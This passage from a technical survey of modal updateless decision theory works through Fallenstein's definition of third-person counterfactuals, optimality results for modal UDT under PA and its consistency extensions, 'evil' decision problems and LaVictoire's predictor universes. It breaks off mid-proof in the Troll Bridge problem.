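At level 0 every check succeeds, so the agent takes action 1. PA counts as inconsistent there, so action 1 earns nothing, and the first check fails from then on. At level 1 the second check succeeds because the agent has not taken action 2 at any lower level. The agent takes action 2 and earns nothing, so the second check also fails from then on. At level 2 the third check succeeds because the agent has taken action 1 only at level 0, where it earned nothing. The agent takes action 1 again and earns the reward, which rules out the third check. From level 3 on, only the fourth check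 succeeds, because action 2 has earned nothing at every level where the agent has taken it. This remains true as the agent keeps taking action 2.

Action 1 is ambiguous because it earns nothing at level 0 and the reward at level 2. Action 2 unambiguously leads to no reward. PA proves this, and modal UDT takes action 2 because of that proof, without ever using its default action.

The proof about action 2 is short and doesn't need the table. If PA were inconsistent, every check would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 because it tries that action first. PA can prove this. So if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent, and in that case action 2 earns nothing.

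The original account is wrong for every agent. From level 1 upwards, action 1 always earns the reward and action 2 never does. An action can therefore be ambiguous only if the agent takes it at level 0 and its outcome there differs from its outcome at some higher level. The agent takes only one action at level 0, so at most one of the two actions is ambiguous, and PA proves at least one outcome for the other.

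If modal UDT tries taking one box first, both actions are ambiguous in the variant of Newcomb's problem where the predictor relies on proofs.

The corrected example still serves Fallenstein's purpose. The definition still returns an error for action 1, so the observer knows not to expect modal UDT to choose well in this universe. The corrected version is arguably a better illustration, because the agent chooses badly even though it has a sound, non-spurious proof. That proof, the only one it has, is about the worse of its two actions, and the agent acts on it. Modal UDT passes over an action with ambiguous counterfactuals whenever it can prove an outcome for another action, even the worst outcome.

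Whether the agent earns the reward depends on the order of its search. If modal UDT tries action 2 first, the same short argument applies with the actions exchanged. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 2, so taking action 1 implies that PA is consistent and that action 1 earns the reward. The agent finds this proof in the first round of its search and takes action 1. Action 2 is now the ambiguous one, with the reward at level 0 and nothing at level 1.

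Ambiguity can affect even the action that an agent takes. For example, the agent (⊤, ⊥) provably takes action 1 and actually earns the reward. But action 1 holds at every level, including level 0, where it earns nothing, so the definition doesn't determine what action 1 leads to. An observer can remove this particular ambiguity by adding the consistency of PA to the axioms.

### Why every action needs an answer

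Judging a choice means comparing it with the alternatives. Fallenstein calls an agent and a universe *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. For such a pair, the agent is *optimal* if no action leads to a better outcome than the action it takes does.

Requiring an answer for every action keeps an agent from counting as optimal merely because its alternatives have no answer. If we compared the agent's action only with alternatives for which the definition gives an answer, the always-Low agent would be optimal, because Low is the only action with an answer. The same would be true of every agent that provably takes one fixed action with a definite outcome. Modal UDT would also count as optimal in the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, even when it takes action 2 and gets nothing, because action 1, the better action, has no answer.

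Accepting any provable conditional as an answer would not help either. A reader of *Third-person counterfactuals* asked whether a case with a refuted action is still fully informative, since GL then proves the true conditionals about that action along with the spurious ones. For the always-Low agent, GL does prove "Hi → 3", which is what a reader of the code would expect. But it also proves "Hi → 2" and "Hi → 1", and GL gives no way to tell that "Hi → 3" is the right one. Fallenstein replied that the definition first checks whether an action is refuted, and treats a conditional as information about the action only if it is not.

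The requirement excludes some cases in which the agent obviously did well, such as the five-and-ten problem when modal UDT tries "take ten" first. PA then proves that the agent does not take the five, so that action has missing counterfactuals and the case is not fully informative. Yet the agent gets the best possible outcome, and nobody needs to know what taking the five would have led to.

Fallenstein therefore introduced a weaker condition. An agent and a universe are *sufficiently informative* if they are fully informative, or if there is an action that GL proves leads to outcome 1, the best outcome. The second condition holds whenever GL refutes an action, because GL then proves that the action leads to every outcome. The five-and-ten problem with "take ten" first is thus sufficiently informative. The second condition also covers some cases where GL refutes no action. One example is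 the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, when modal UDT tries action 2 first. GL refutes neither action there, and one of them is ambiguous, but GL proves that action 1 earns the reward.

The definition of optimality must also be extended. An agent is optimal in the extended sense if either it actually obtains outcome 1, or the case is fully informative and the agent is optimal in the original sense.

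For modal UDT, this means that missing counterfactuals are never a problem. If GL refutes any of its actions, the case is sufficiently informative. Any case with modal UDT that is not sufficiently informative must have at least one ambiguous action.

### Modal UDT is optimal when it has enough information

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal, in the extended sense, in every sufficiently informative case. A case can meet that condition in two ways, and the proof for each relies on the best-first order of the search.

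In the fully informative case, let j be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i be an action that leads to it.

1. Suppose the search succeeded for some action and an outcome better than j. GL would then prove that the action brings the better outcome. GL refutes no action in a fully informative case, so the action would *lead to* the better outcome. This contradicts the choice of j, so every check for a better outcome fails.
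2. The search therefore reaches outcome j. It stops at action i at the latest, because GL proves that action i brings outcome j. It may stop earlier, at another action for which GL proves the same.
3. The agent takes the action at which the search stops. GL proves that this action brings outcome j and does not refute it, so the action leads to j.

No action leads to anything better than j, so the agent is optimal.

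Step 1 uses the requirement on every action. If GL refuted even one action, the search would succeed for that action and outcome 1, regardless of what the action would really lead to. The first proof would then fail, and the second would apply instead.

**Some action provably brings the best outcome.** Let i be an action for which GL proves Ai → U1.

1. The search stops in its first round, at action i or earlier. Call the action at which it stops k.
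2. The agent takes action k, so Ak is true.
3. GL proves Ak → U1. GL is sound, so Ak → U1 is true as well.
4. Therefore U1 is true, and the agent obtains the best outcome.

The proof about i guarantees that the search stops in the first round, even if GL refutes action i and the proof is spurious. The proof about k is the one that matters, and the agent makes its "if" part true by taking k.

The first proof covers the five-and-ten problem when modal UDT tries "take five" first, and the second covers the case where it tries "take ten" first.

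The universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent shows that neither proof extends further. When action 1 comes first, it is ambiguous, so the case isn't fully informative. GL doesn't prove the reward for either action, and the agent takes action 2 and gets no reward.

The second alternative is safe for modal UDT but gives little information about other agents. The always-Low agent satisfies it, because GL proves that Hi brings 3. Soares's universe is therefore sufficiently informative for this agent, although GL provides no real information about Hi or Med. The agent doesn't get 3, so it is not optimal under the extended definition. This is correct in Soares's universe. But the universe where every action brings 1 has the same formulas, so the agent is also not optimal there under the definition, even though no action could have brought more. Full informativeness is therefore better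 for judging arbitrary agents.

### An agent judged by its own standard

Fallenstein called this optimality result "rather trivial", and it does follow directly from the definitions. Modal UDT ranks its actions by the outcomes that GL proves for them, and the definition of "leads to" also assigns each action the outcome that GL proves for it. In a fully informative case the two rankings are identical, so the action modal UDT picks is also the one that leads to the best outcome.

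Any agent that maximizes a quantity is optimal when its choices are judged by that same quantity, calculated in the same way. Even Benson-Tilsen's misled agent, which takes the five, chooses correctly by its own measure, because it assigns a value of 5 to taking the five and 0 to taking the ten. Optimality by a shared measure is evidence of a good choice only if there is some independent reason to trust that measure.

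Fallenstein's measure is at least better than that one. The misled agent takes the five at every level, so GL proves that it does not take the ten. Under the definition, counterfactuals for the ten are therefore missing, so an observer who uses it will not conclude that the ten was worth nothing.

Part of what the two proofs establish doesn't depend on the measure. In the second, the agent really obtains the best outcome in the universe, and this conclusion involves no counterfactual. In the first, soundness guarantees that the agent really obtains outcome j. The claim that the other actions would not have brought more rests on the definition alone. It is about what happens at levels where the agent acts differently, so it is only as reliable as those levels are as a guide to what the other actions would lead to.

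In the five-and-ten problem, these counterfactuals are a good guide because taking the five brings five dollars at every level. The definition doesn't guarantee this for other universes. Fallenstein still considered the definition useful as a third-person counterpart to the way modal UDT reasons about itself. Fallenstein also spelled out the conditions carefully because modal UDT can take what looks like the wrong action even in a fully informative universe, where every action has a definite and non-spurious answer.

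## Comparing the agent with other agents, and adding axioms

Fallenstein's definition compares an agent's action with other actions of the same agent. The physical question is whether a different agent would have obtained a better outcome in its place. This is easier to answer, because we can put each agent into the problem and calculate what it gets. The comparison is fair only if the universe doesn't reward or punish agents for their source code.

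### Problems in which only the action counts

A decision problem is *extensional* if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. A version of Newcomb's problem is not extensional if the predictor empties the large box for every agent running Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, because such an agent gets less than another agent does for the same action.

Fallenstein requires GL to prove that the problem has this property. A problem P is *provably extensional* if GL proves

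(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b stand for any two lists of action formulas, and a ↔ b means that the lists agree formula by formula. If the action variables in P never appear inside a box, this is an ordinary tautology. The five-and-ten problem and Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem are therefore provably extensional. So is the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. Its formulas contain □⊥, but no action variable appears inside that box.

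The variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on proofs does not qualify, because two agents may both take only the large box when PA can prove this about only one of them. The predictor then fills the box only for that agent.

In an extensional problem, each action i has one true outcome, f(i). An agent that always takes action i gets f(i), and so does every other agent that takes it. The best outcome any agent can get is therefore the best of f(1), ..., f(m).

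This standard is useful in the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent. If modal UDT checks action 1 first, it takes action 2 and gets no reward. Fallenstein's definition was not enough to fully evaluate that choice, because action 1 had ambiguous counterfactuals. Under the physical comparison, modal UDT did worse than it could have, because an agent that always takes action 1 gets the reward.

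### Every decision theory has an evil problem

No decision theory does best on every extensional problem. A LessWrong member called drnickbone argued this informally, using variants of Newcomb's problem. In one, the predictor simulates an agent that runs timeless decision theory and fills the large box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The real agent, which may run any theory, then chooses. An agent running timeless decision theory reasons that its choice will match the simulated agent's, so it takes only the large box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

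Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about GL. For any decision theory T with at least two actions, there is an "evil" problem that gives the second-best outcome to an agent that acts as T would and the best outcome to an agent that acts differently. To build it, let b stand for T's action on this same problem, and let a stand for the action of the agent that actually faces it:

F1(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b)

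F2(a, b) = a ↔ b

All other outcomes are impossible. By the fixed-point theorem, there are formulas B equivalent to what T does in the universe F(B, B). The evil problem is then P(a) = F(a, B).

This is less circular than it looks, because B always agrees with itself, and so F(B, B) means that the second-best outcome occurs. B is therefore whatever T does in a universe that provably returns the second-best outcome regardless of the action. The variables for the actual agent never appear inside a box, so the problem is provably extensional.

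For modal UDT with two actions and two outcomes, the levels come out as follows:

| Level | First check to succeed | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 → best | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | action 2 → best | 2 | second-best |
| 2 and above | action 1 → second-best | 1 | second-best |

Modal UDT really takes action 1. An agent that always takes action 2 differs from modal UDT at every level except level 1, so that agent really gets the best outcome. Modal UDT therefore fails by the physical standard.

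Under Fallenstein's logical definition, the case is fully informative and modal UDT is instead optimal. Modal UDT takes each action at some level and gets the second-best outcome at every level, so both actions lead to that outcome and neither leads to anything better. If modal UDT had taken action 2, the copy of its reasoning inside the problem would have too, whereas a rival can change its own action without changing that copy.

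For other decision theories T, the logical definition may not give an outcome for every action. GL proves that T gets the second-best outcome on its own evil problem, so every action that GL doesn't refute leads to that outcome. But if T always takes action 1, GL refutes action 2, and the definition doesn't determine what action 2 would lead to.

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different questions. Someone choosing a program for this problem should install one that takes action 2, but it doesn't follow that modal UDT, once installed, had a better action available.

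One commenter saw the construction as a computational trick. On this view, the evil problem contains a question slightly too hard for the agent it targets, but a rival allowed to think longer can answer it. The first agent could do just as well if it were told what the rival decides. An agent that always takes action 2 does no thinking, but someone has to know what modal UDT does before choosing that agent over one that always takes action 1. This raises the question of whether modal UDT would succeed if it knew more.

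### A true axiom for each problem

Modal UDT can succeed on any provably extensional problem if one adds a suitable true axiom to PA. Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran first proved a result of this kind for agents whose proofs have a limited length, and Fallenstein then gave the version for GL:

For every provably extensional problem P, there is a true formula φ without variables such that modal UDT does as well on P as any agent can when it searches for proofs in PA + φ.

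GL has no separate symbol for provability in PA + φ, but it can express it using □, because PA + φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X. The agent can therefore check □(φ → (Ai → Uj)) instead of □(Ai → Uj). The new check succeeds if Ai → Uj holds at every lower level where φ holds.

Fallenstein chooses a φ that states the true outcome of every action i, in the form "an agent that always takes action i gets outcome f(i)". GL can express each of these statements because substituting a constant agent into P gives a formula without variables.

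The proof has three steps. Let j be the best outcome that any agent can get, and let i be an action with f(i) = j.

1. If the agent takes action i, it takes the same action as the agent that always takes i. Since the problem is provably extensional, GL proves that both get the same outcome, and φ says that this outcome is j. PA + φ therefore proves Ai → Uj.
2. The search therefore stops at action i and outcome j at the latest. Suppose it stops at action k and outcome l, where l is at least as good as j. The agent takes action k. PA is sound and φ is true, so the theorem Ak → Ul is true as well, and the agent really gets outcome l.
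3. No agent can get anything better than j, so l is j.

The proof compares only outcomes that agents actually get, not what would have happened if the agent had taken another action. It therefore avoids the worry that Fallenstein's logical result evaluates modal UDT by its own standard. It also doesn't require the case to be fully informative.

In the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, Fallenstein's φ reduces to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. With this axiom, modal UDT ignores level 0, the only level where action 1 earns nothing. It takes action 1 at every level and gets the reward.

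In the evil problem for modal UDT, φ reduces to "modal UDT without the axiom takes action 1". Modal UDT with the axiom therefore takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

Even with φ, which gives the outcome of every action, an agent can fail to pick the best one. In the five-and-ten problem, PA already proves what an agent that always takes the five would get, and what one that always takes the ten would get. φ therefore adds nothing, and Benson-Tilsen's misled agent still takes the five. Modal UDT can use the information safely because it searches for the best outcomes first. One could also object that φ contains the answer. This does limit the theorem's practical value, since somebody has to find φ, and finding it may be as hard as solving the problem.

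The theorem supplies an axiom φ for each problem. No single axiom works for all of them, because once φ is fixed, modal UDT with that axiom is just another decision theory and has an evil problem of its own.

### From special axioms to consistency

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version of the optimality result that compares modal UDT with one rival at a time. Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Suppose a decision theory T takes action i on a provably extensional problem and gets outcome j. If φ is true and PA + φ proves both these facts, then modal UDT with φ gets outcome j or better.

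The proof is similar. PA + φ proves that T takes action i and gets j. By extensionality, it also proves that modal UDT would get j by taking i. The search therefore stops at that pair or earlier, and soundness guarantees that modal UDT gets the outcome in the pair where it stops.

In this version, the axiom no longer has to list the outcome of every action. The agent only has to be able to work out what its rival does and what outcome the rival gets. If it can do that for a rival that performs as well as any agent can, it performs equally well.

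A comment under the same post reports that Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found a further simplification that removes the need for special axioms. The formula □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front, holds exactly at the levels below n. Adding its negation, ¬□ⁿ⊥, as an axiom therefore makes the agent ignore the first n levels.

Every formula without variables has its real truth value from some level onward. If n is at least that level, PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves the formula if it is true and refutes it if it is false. Fallenstein's φ is a single formula of this kind, so for each problem, ¬□ⁿ⊥ with n large enough implies φ and can replace it.

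These axioms have a simple meaning:

- ¬□⊥ says that PA is consistent.
- ¬□□⊥ says that PA remains consistent when one adds ¬□⊥ as an axiom.
- Each later formula says the same about PA with the previous formula added.

Researchers call the resulting systems PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Anyone who believes that PA is sound already accepts all of these axioms, and none of them refers to a particular decision problem. This largely meets the objection that φ gives away the answer. Only how large n must be still depends on the problem.

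In modal UDT's evil problem, n = 2 is enough. The table compares modal UDT in PA+2 with the PA version that the problem targets.

| Level | Action in PA+2 | Action of the targeted version | Outcome in PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | best |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | second-best |
| 3 and above | 2 | 1 | best |

Up to level 2, the new agent has no lower level to consult, so every check succeeds and it takes action 1. At level 3, it consults only level 2, where action 1 brought the second-best outcome. It therefore takes action 2 and keeps doing so.

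No single n works for every problem, because for each n there is an evil problem that modal UDT in PA+n fails to solve. An agent in a stronger system can solve that problem, but there is another evil problem that it fails to solve.

The simplification relies on formulas without variables eventually settling on a truth value. The comment first called this an unpublished folk theorem, but a follow-up noted that Boolos had already proved it. The follow-up also reports that Fallenstein checked that the optimality result should hold for modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

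### Universes that reward being predictable

The optimality theorem covers universes that run the agent. It fails for universes that make predictions by looking for proofs about the agent, even very simple ones. Patrick LaVictoire, who had worked with Fallenstein on the modal prisoner's dilemma, found a pair of such universes with help from Herreshoff. The agent can take action a or action b, and the outcome is either good or bad:

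- Universe 1 returns the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes a.
- Universe 2 returns the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes b.

An agent that always takes a gets the good outcome in Universe 1, and an agent that always takes b gets it in Universe 2. But no modal decision theory gets the good outcome in both.

The formulas of a decision theory refer to the universe only inside boxes, and every box is true at level 0, so a decision theory takes the same action at level 0 in both universes. It gets the good outcome in Universe 1 only if it takes a at every level, because otherwise PA cannot prove that it takes a, and in Universe 2 only if it takes b at every level. These requirements conflict at level 0, so no decision theory gets the good outcome in both universes.

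If modal UDT tries a first, it succeeds in Universe 1, where it takes a at every level. In Universe 2, it takes a at levels 0 and 1, and b from level 2 upwards. It therefore takes b, as the good outcome requires, but the outcome is bad because PA can't prove that it does.

Neither universe is extensional, since two agents that both take b can get different outcomes if PA can prove this about only one of them. LaVictoire took these universes to show that the optimality results cover only what might be called truly one-player games. In games with several players, each player's behaviour may depend on what it can prove about the others, so one shouldn't expect much optimality. He was also unhappy with the name "modal UDT", because an agent that fails in these universes doesn't do what the philosophical idea of updateless decision theory seems to require.

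A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers the same pair of universes with stronger predictors that search for proofs in PA+100. LaVictoire's original proof, which relied on Gödel's second theorem, no longer applies directly because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. The commenter concluded that an agent could win in both universes by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. More generally, the commenter thought that with N actions and a predictor that uses PA+M, a decision theory could win in all N corresponding universes exactly when M is at least N − 1.

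This is mistaken for decision theories as Fallenstein defines them, as the levels show. Levels 0 to 99 don't affect what is provable in PA+100, so at every level up to 100 the predictor has no lower level to check. Its check therefore succeeds, and both universes return the good outcome. A decision theory's action at level 100 depends only on what the universe does at lower levels, where the two universes are identical, so the action is the same in both. But for PA+100 to prove that the agent takes a, the agent must take a at level 100, and likewise for b. The same argument works for any M, so a stronger predictor doesn't make the pair winnable.

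The post is about *escalating* modal UDT, an agent that uses a stronger system for each successive check, starting with PA+1, then PA+2, and so on. This lets it prove during a late check that the earlier checks failed, which ordinary modal UDT can't do because the proof would require proving that PA is consistent. LaVictoire had conjectured that if this agent faced a predictor using PA+M, with M larger than the number of checks, the predictor would always be right and the agent would take the action that is best when the predictor is right.

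Two small universes are counterexamples to both parts. In each, the agent gets 5 for taking b, and what it gets for taking a depends on whether PA+M proves that the agent takes b.

| | PA+M proves that the agent takes b | PA+M doesn't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Universe X: payment for a | 10 | 0 |
| Universe Y: payment for a | 0 | 10 |

In Universe X, the agent first looks for a proof that taking a pays 10. If it found one, it would take a, and the theorem could be true only if PA+M had proved that the agent takes b. That would make PA+M unsound, so the search fails and the agent takes b for 5. But PA+M can't prove that the agent takes b. At level M, every statement counts as provable in PA+M, so a has paid 10 at every level so far and the agent takes a.

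In Universe Y, PA+M predicts that the agent takes b. To prove that taking a yields 10, the agent would have to prove that PA+M doesn't wrongly predict b, but its first check is too weak to prove that PA+M is consistent. The agent therefore takes b and gets 5, whereas an agent that always takes a gets 10.

Stronger axioms thus help the agent answer difficult questions about an action's consequences, but they don't give it a general advantage over a predictor that proves statements about the agent.

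### Allowing axioms in the definition of "leads to"

If added axioms improve the agent, they might also improve the observer's definition. LaVictoire suggested this in the comments on *Third-person counterfactuals*. Under his amended definition, action i leads to outcome j if there is a true formula φ without variables such that

1. GL proves φ → (Ai → Uj), and
2. GL does not prove φ → ¬Ai.

In other words, the original definition must give j in PA + φ for some true axiom φ. Fallenstein liked the idea and replied that we only need to consider formulas of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, by the argument from levels.

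It turns out that this restriction is necessary, because otherwise the same action can lead to different outcomes. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 exactly when □□⊥ holds, which is at levels 0 and 1. Suppose also that the universe returns outcome 3 when □⊥ holds, which is at level 0, and outcome 1 at all other levels. The original definition finds action 1 ambiguous. With an added axiom, the answer depends on the axiom:

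| Axiom φ | Levels at which φ holds | Where the agent takes action 1 among them | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ | 1 and above | level 1 | outcome 1 |
| □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥ | 0, and 2 and above | level 0 | outcome 3 |

Both axioms are true because they hold at all high levels. Under LaVictoire's wording, action 1 therefore leads to both the best outcome and the third-best.

This applies beyond the example. An action the agent doesn't actually take occurs at only finitely many levels. For each of those levels, some true formula excludes the others, so an observer could choose whichever of the outcomes at those levels they preferred.

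Consistency axioms don't allow this, because they remove levels only from the bottom. In the example, n = 0 leaves both levels and gives no answer, n = 1 leaves level 1 and gives outcome 1, and any larger n removes action 1. In general, if two values of n both give an answer, the smaller n leaves every level that the larger n leaves, so the answers agree.

With that restriction, the amended definition is simple to apply. For an action that the agent doesn't really take, the answer is the outcome at the highest level where the agent takes it. For the action that the agent does take, the answer is the outcome it really gets. There are no more ambiguous counterfactuals, and only an action that the agent takes at no level, which PA therefore refutes, still has no answer.

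In the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, suppose again that modal UDT tries action 1 first. Level 2 is the highest level at which it takes that action, and it earns the reward there, so the amended answer is that action 1 leads to the reward. Modal UDT actually takes action 2 and gets nothing, so it chose badly, which agrees with the physical comparison.

The two standards still disagree about the evil problem, because modal UDT gets the second-best outcome there at every level, so removing levels changes nothing. A drawback of the amendment is that the judgment about an untaken action may now rest on one level, and there is no obvious reason why the last level at which the agent takes an action should be the best guide to that action's outcome.

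Fallenstein also proposed an agent that uses this idea. It would first try to prove an outcome for every action in PA. If it failed for some action, it would try again in PA+1, and so on up to a fixed limit. Fallenstein hoped that raising the limit would bring such agents closer to optimality under LaVictoire's definition, but left this to be worked out. In the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, one extra attempt is enough. With action 1 first, the agent makes the same choices as modal UDT up to level 2. At level 3 it finds action 1 ambiguous in PA and moves to PA+1, where action 1 provably earns the reward, so it takes action 1 from that level on.

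## A definite answer that looks wrong

Fallenstein's definition usually returns an error when there isn't enough information to determine an action's outcome. In a follow-up post, Fallenstein described a universe where the definition instead assigns one outcome to each of the agent's two actions, and one of these outcomes looks wrong.

### A penalty that no agent ever pays

The problem is a variant of the five-and-ten problem with three outcomes. Action 2 always brings outcome 2. Action 1 brings outcome 1, the best, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. In that case, action 1 brings outcome 3, the worst:

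P1(a1, a2) = a1 ∧ ¬□¬a1

P2(a1, a2) = a2

P3(a1, a2) = a1 ∧ □¬a1

The formula ¬□¬a1 means that PA doesn't refute action 1, or equivalently that the agent takes action 1 in at least one model of PA. Fallenstein suggested reading it as the claim that the action "was possible". Under this reading, an agent that takes action 1 does well if the action was possible and badly if it wasn't.

No agent ever incurs the penalty. PA is sound, so if it proves that an agent doesn't take action 1, the agent doesn't take it. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets outcome 1. The simplest such agent is (⊤, ⊥), which takes action 1 without reasoning. For this agent, P1 reduces to ¬□⊥, which is true because PA is consistent. Action 1 therefore seems clearly better, but modal UDT takes action 2.

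### Why modal UDT takes action 2

Fallenstein's proof concerns the sentence X, defined as A1 → □¬A1, which means that if modal UDT takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, GL proves X if it proves □X → X, so we can assume □X and try to derive X.

1. By □X, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, then PA refutes action 1. Taking action 1 while PA refutes it brings outcome 3, so PA proves A1 → U3.
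2. Now suppose that the agent takes action 1. PA always proves that action 2 brings outcome 2, so the search stops at that check at the latest. To stop at action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 brings outcome 1 or outcome 2.
3. PA therefore proves two different outcomes for action 1. The universe returns only one outcome, so PA refutes action 1.

Given □X, then, A1 implies □¬A1, which is X. GL therefore proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X itself.

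Since GL proves X, it also proves that action 1 leads to outcome 3. The agent actually takes action 2, because if it took action 1, X would imply that PA proves it doesn't, and PA would be unsound.

The levels show the same result without Löb's theorem. Here modal UDT tries action 1 first.

| Level | First check to succeed | Action | Does PA refute action 1 at this level? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
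| 0 | action 1 → outcome 1 | 1 | yes | 3 |
| 1 | action 2 → outcome 1 | 2 | no | 2 |
| 2 and above | action 2 → outcome 2 | 2 | no | 2 |

At level 0 every boxed statement holds, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes action 1. Because □¬A1 is one of these statements, the agent gets outcome 3. This outcome makes the first check fail at every higher level. At level 1 the agent takes action 2 because it hasn't taken that action at any lower level. From level 2 on, it takes action 2 because there is a sound proof that doing so brings outcome 2.

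Reversing the search order doesn't help. If modal UDT tries action 2 first, it takes action 2 at level 0. At level 1 it takes action 1. Because it did not take action 1 at level 0, PA counts as refuting that action, and the agent gets outcome 3. From level 2 on, the agent takes action 2.

### Why the definition raises no alarm

Modal UDT takes each action at some level, and each action has the same outcome wherever the agent takes it. By Fallenstein's definition, action 1 leads to outcome 3 and action 2 leads to outcome 2. The case is fully informative, and modal UDT counts as optimal because it takes the action with the better outcome. An observer who relied on the definition would conclude that the agent avoided a bad result by not taking action 1.

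Fallenstein considered whether this was any worse than the earlier failures, since every decision theory does badly on its own evil problem, which is much simpler. But the definition handles the evil problem sensibly, and it returns an error in the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent. In the new problem, it certifies a choice that Fallenstein called "arguably suboptimal" without returning an error.

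This answer results from how the definition evaluates action 1, the untaken action. It uses only the models in which modal UDT takes action 1. In this problem, those are all models in which PA "proves" that it doesn't, and they are exactly the models in which the universe imposes the penalty.

Fallenstein stated this as a general fact about agents that follow the chicken rule, but it has an exception. In the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent, modal UDT with action 1 first takes that action at level 0 and again at level 2, where PA no longer counts as refuting it.

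A weaker claim holds for every agent, including agents without a chicken rule. If an agent takes action 1 at any level, there is a lowest level at which it does so. □¬A1 holds at that level because the agent doesn't take action 1 at any level below it. In Fallenstein's problem, the agent therefore gets outcome 3 at that lowest level and outcome 1 at every higher level where it takes action 1.

So the definition never gives the answer that action 1 leads to outcome 1, for any agent in this problem. If the agent takes action 1 at exactly one level, the answer is outcome 3. If it takes the action at several levels, the counterfactuals are ambiguous, and if it takes the action at none, they are missing. Even (⊤, ⊥), which takes action 1 and gets outcome 1, receives an error.

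In the earlier universe, modal UDT went back to action 1 only because action 2 earned nothing. In the new problem, action 2 brings an acceptable outcome, so the agent has no reason to return to action 1 after level 0. Since the agent takes action 1 at only one level, no second outcome can make that action ambiguous.

### Trying stronger axioms

Consistency axioms helped modal UDT with the evil problem, so they might help here too. Fallenstein's post is contradictory about whether they do. Fallenstein first states that modal UDT takes action 2 even with a proof system stronger than PA, but later states that the proof works only for PA.

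The levels settle the question for the post's search order, which tries action 1 first. Suppose the agent uses PA+1, while the penalty still depends on what PA proves.

| Level | Action in PA+1 | Does PA refute action 1 at this level? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 2 and above | 1 | no | 1 |

The agent ignores level 0. At level 1 it has no lower level to consult, so it takes action 1 again, and this time it gets outcome 1. From then on, it can prove that action 1 brings outcome 1. So the later statement in the post is the correct one, and PA+n gives the same result for any n ≥ 1.

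But the success depends on trying action 1 first. If the agent in PA+1 tries action 2 first, it takes action 2 at levels 0 and 1. At level 2 it takes action 1 for the first time and gets outcome 3, and level 2 is high enough for the agent to take that outcome into account. From level 3 on, it takes action 2. The same thing happens in PA+n for every n, one level higher each time n increases by one, so no consistency axiom is strong enough with this search order.

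This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which applies only to provably extensional problems. Fallenstein thought that this problem was probably not provably extensional but hadn't tried to prove it. A comparison of two agents at level 1 confirms the suspicion:

- If a1 is ⊤, the agent also takes action 1 at level 0. PA doesn't refute the action at level 1, so the outcome is 1.
- If a1 is ¬□⊥, the agent doesn't take action 1 at level 0. PA counts as refuting the action at level 1, so the outcome is 3.

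Both agents take action 1 at level 1 but get different outcomes there, so GL cannot prove that the problem is extensional, meaning that the outcome depends only on the action. The problem is in fact extensional, because every agent that really takes action 1 gets outcome 1 and every agent that really takes action 2 gets outcome 2. The physical comparison therefore clearly counts against modal UDT, even though the theorem does not guarantee that more axioms will improve its choice.

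Even if a stronger agent tries action 1 first, it solves only this particular problem. Fallenstein noted that one can define an analogous problem for any stronger system. For PA+1, the penalty applies if PA+1 proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent in PA+1 then takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1 and gets outcome 3 both times, because level 0 affects neither the agent nor the universe. From level 2 on, it takes action 2. An agent in PA+2 solves this problem if it tries action 1 first, but there is a matching problem for PA+2.

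### Trying to repair the definition

For an action the agent doesn't actually take, LaVictoire's amendment, restricted to consistency axioms, uses the highest level at which the agent does take it. For modal UDT in PA, level 0 is the only such level for action 1, so the amended answer is still outcome 3.

Fallenstein proposed an agent that moves to PA+1 when it cannot prove an outcome for every action in PA. It doesn't do better here either. PA proves an outcome for both actions, so the agent stays in PA and takes action 2, as modal UDT does.

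Adding an explicit chicken rule changes only some of the reasons for the agent's actions. At level 0, PA counts as refuting both actions, so the agent takes action 1 because it checks that one first. At level 1, it takes action 2 because PA still counts as refuting it. From level 2 on, the rule no longer applies, and the agent takes action 2 because action 1 led to outcome 3 at level 0.

These attempts all determine an action's outcome from the levels at which the agent takes that action. For modal UDT in PA, no level combines action 1 with outcome 1, so any such definition can return only outcome 3 or an error for action 1.

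### The troll under the bridge

A better-known problem has nearly the same structure. Abram Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat and, with less certainty, the story to Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up.

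In the version for proof-based agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent:
            return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

PA is consistent, so any agent that crosses gets 10. Suppose modal UDT tries crossing first. The following argument in PA shows that it expects an explosion.

1. Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and that the agent crosses.
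2. PA always proves that not crossing brings 0. The agent therefore crosses only if PA also proves that crossing brings 10 or 0.
3. PA then proves two different amounts for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
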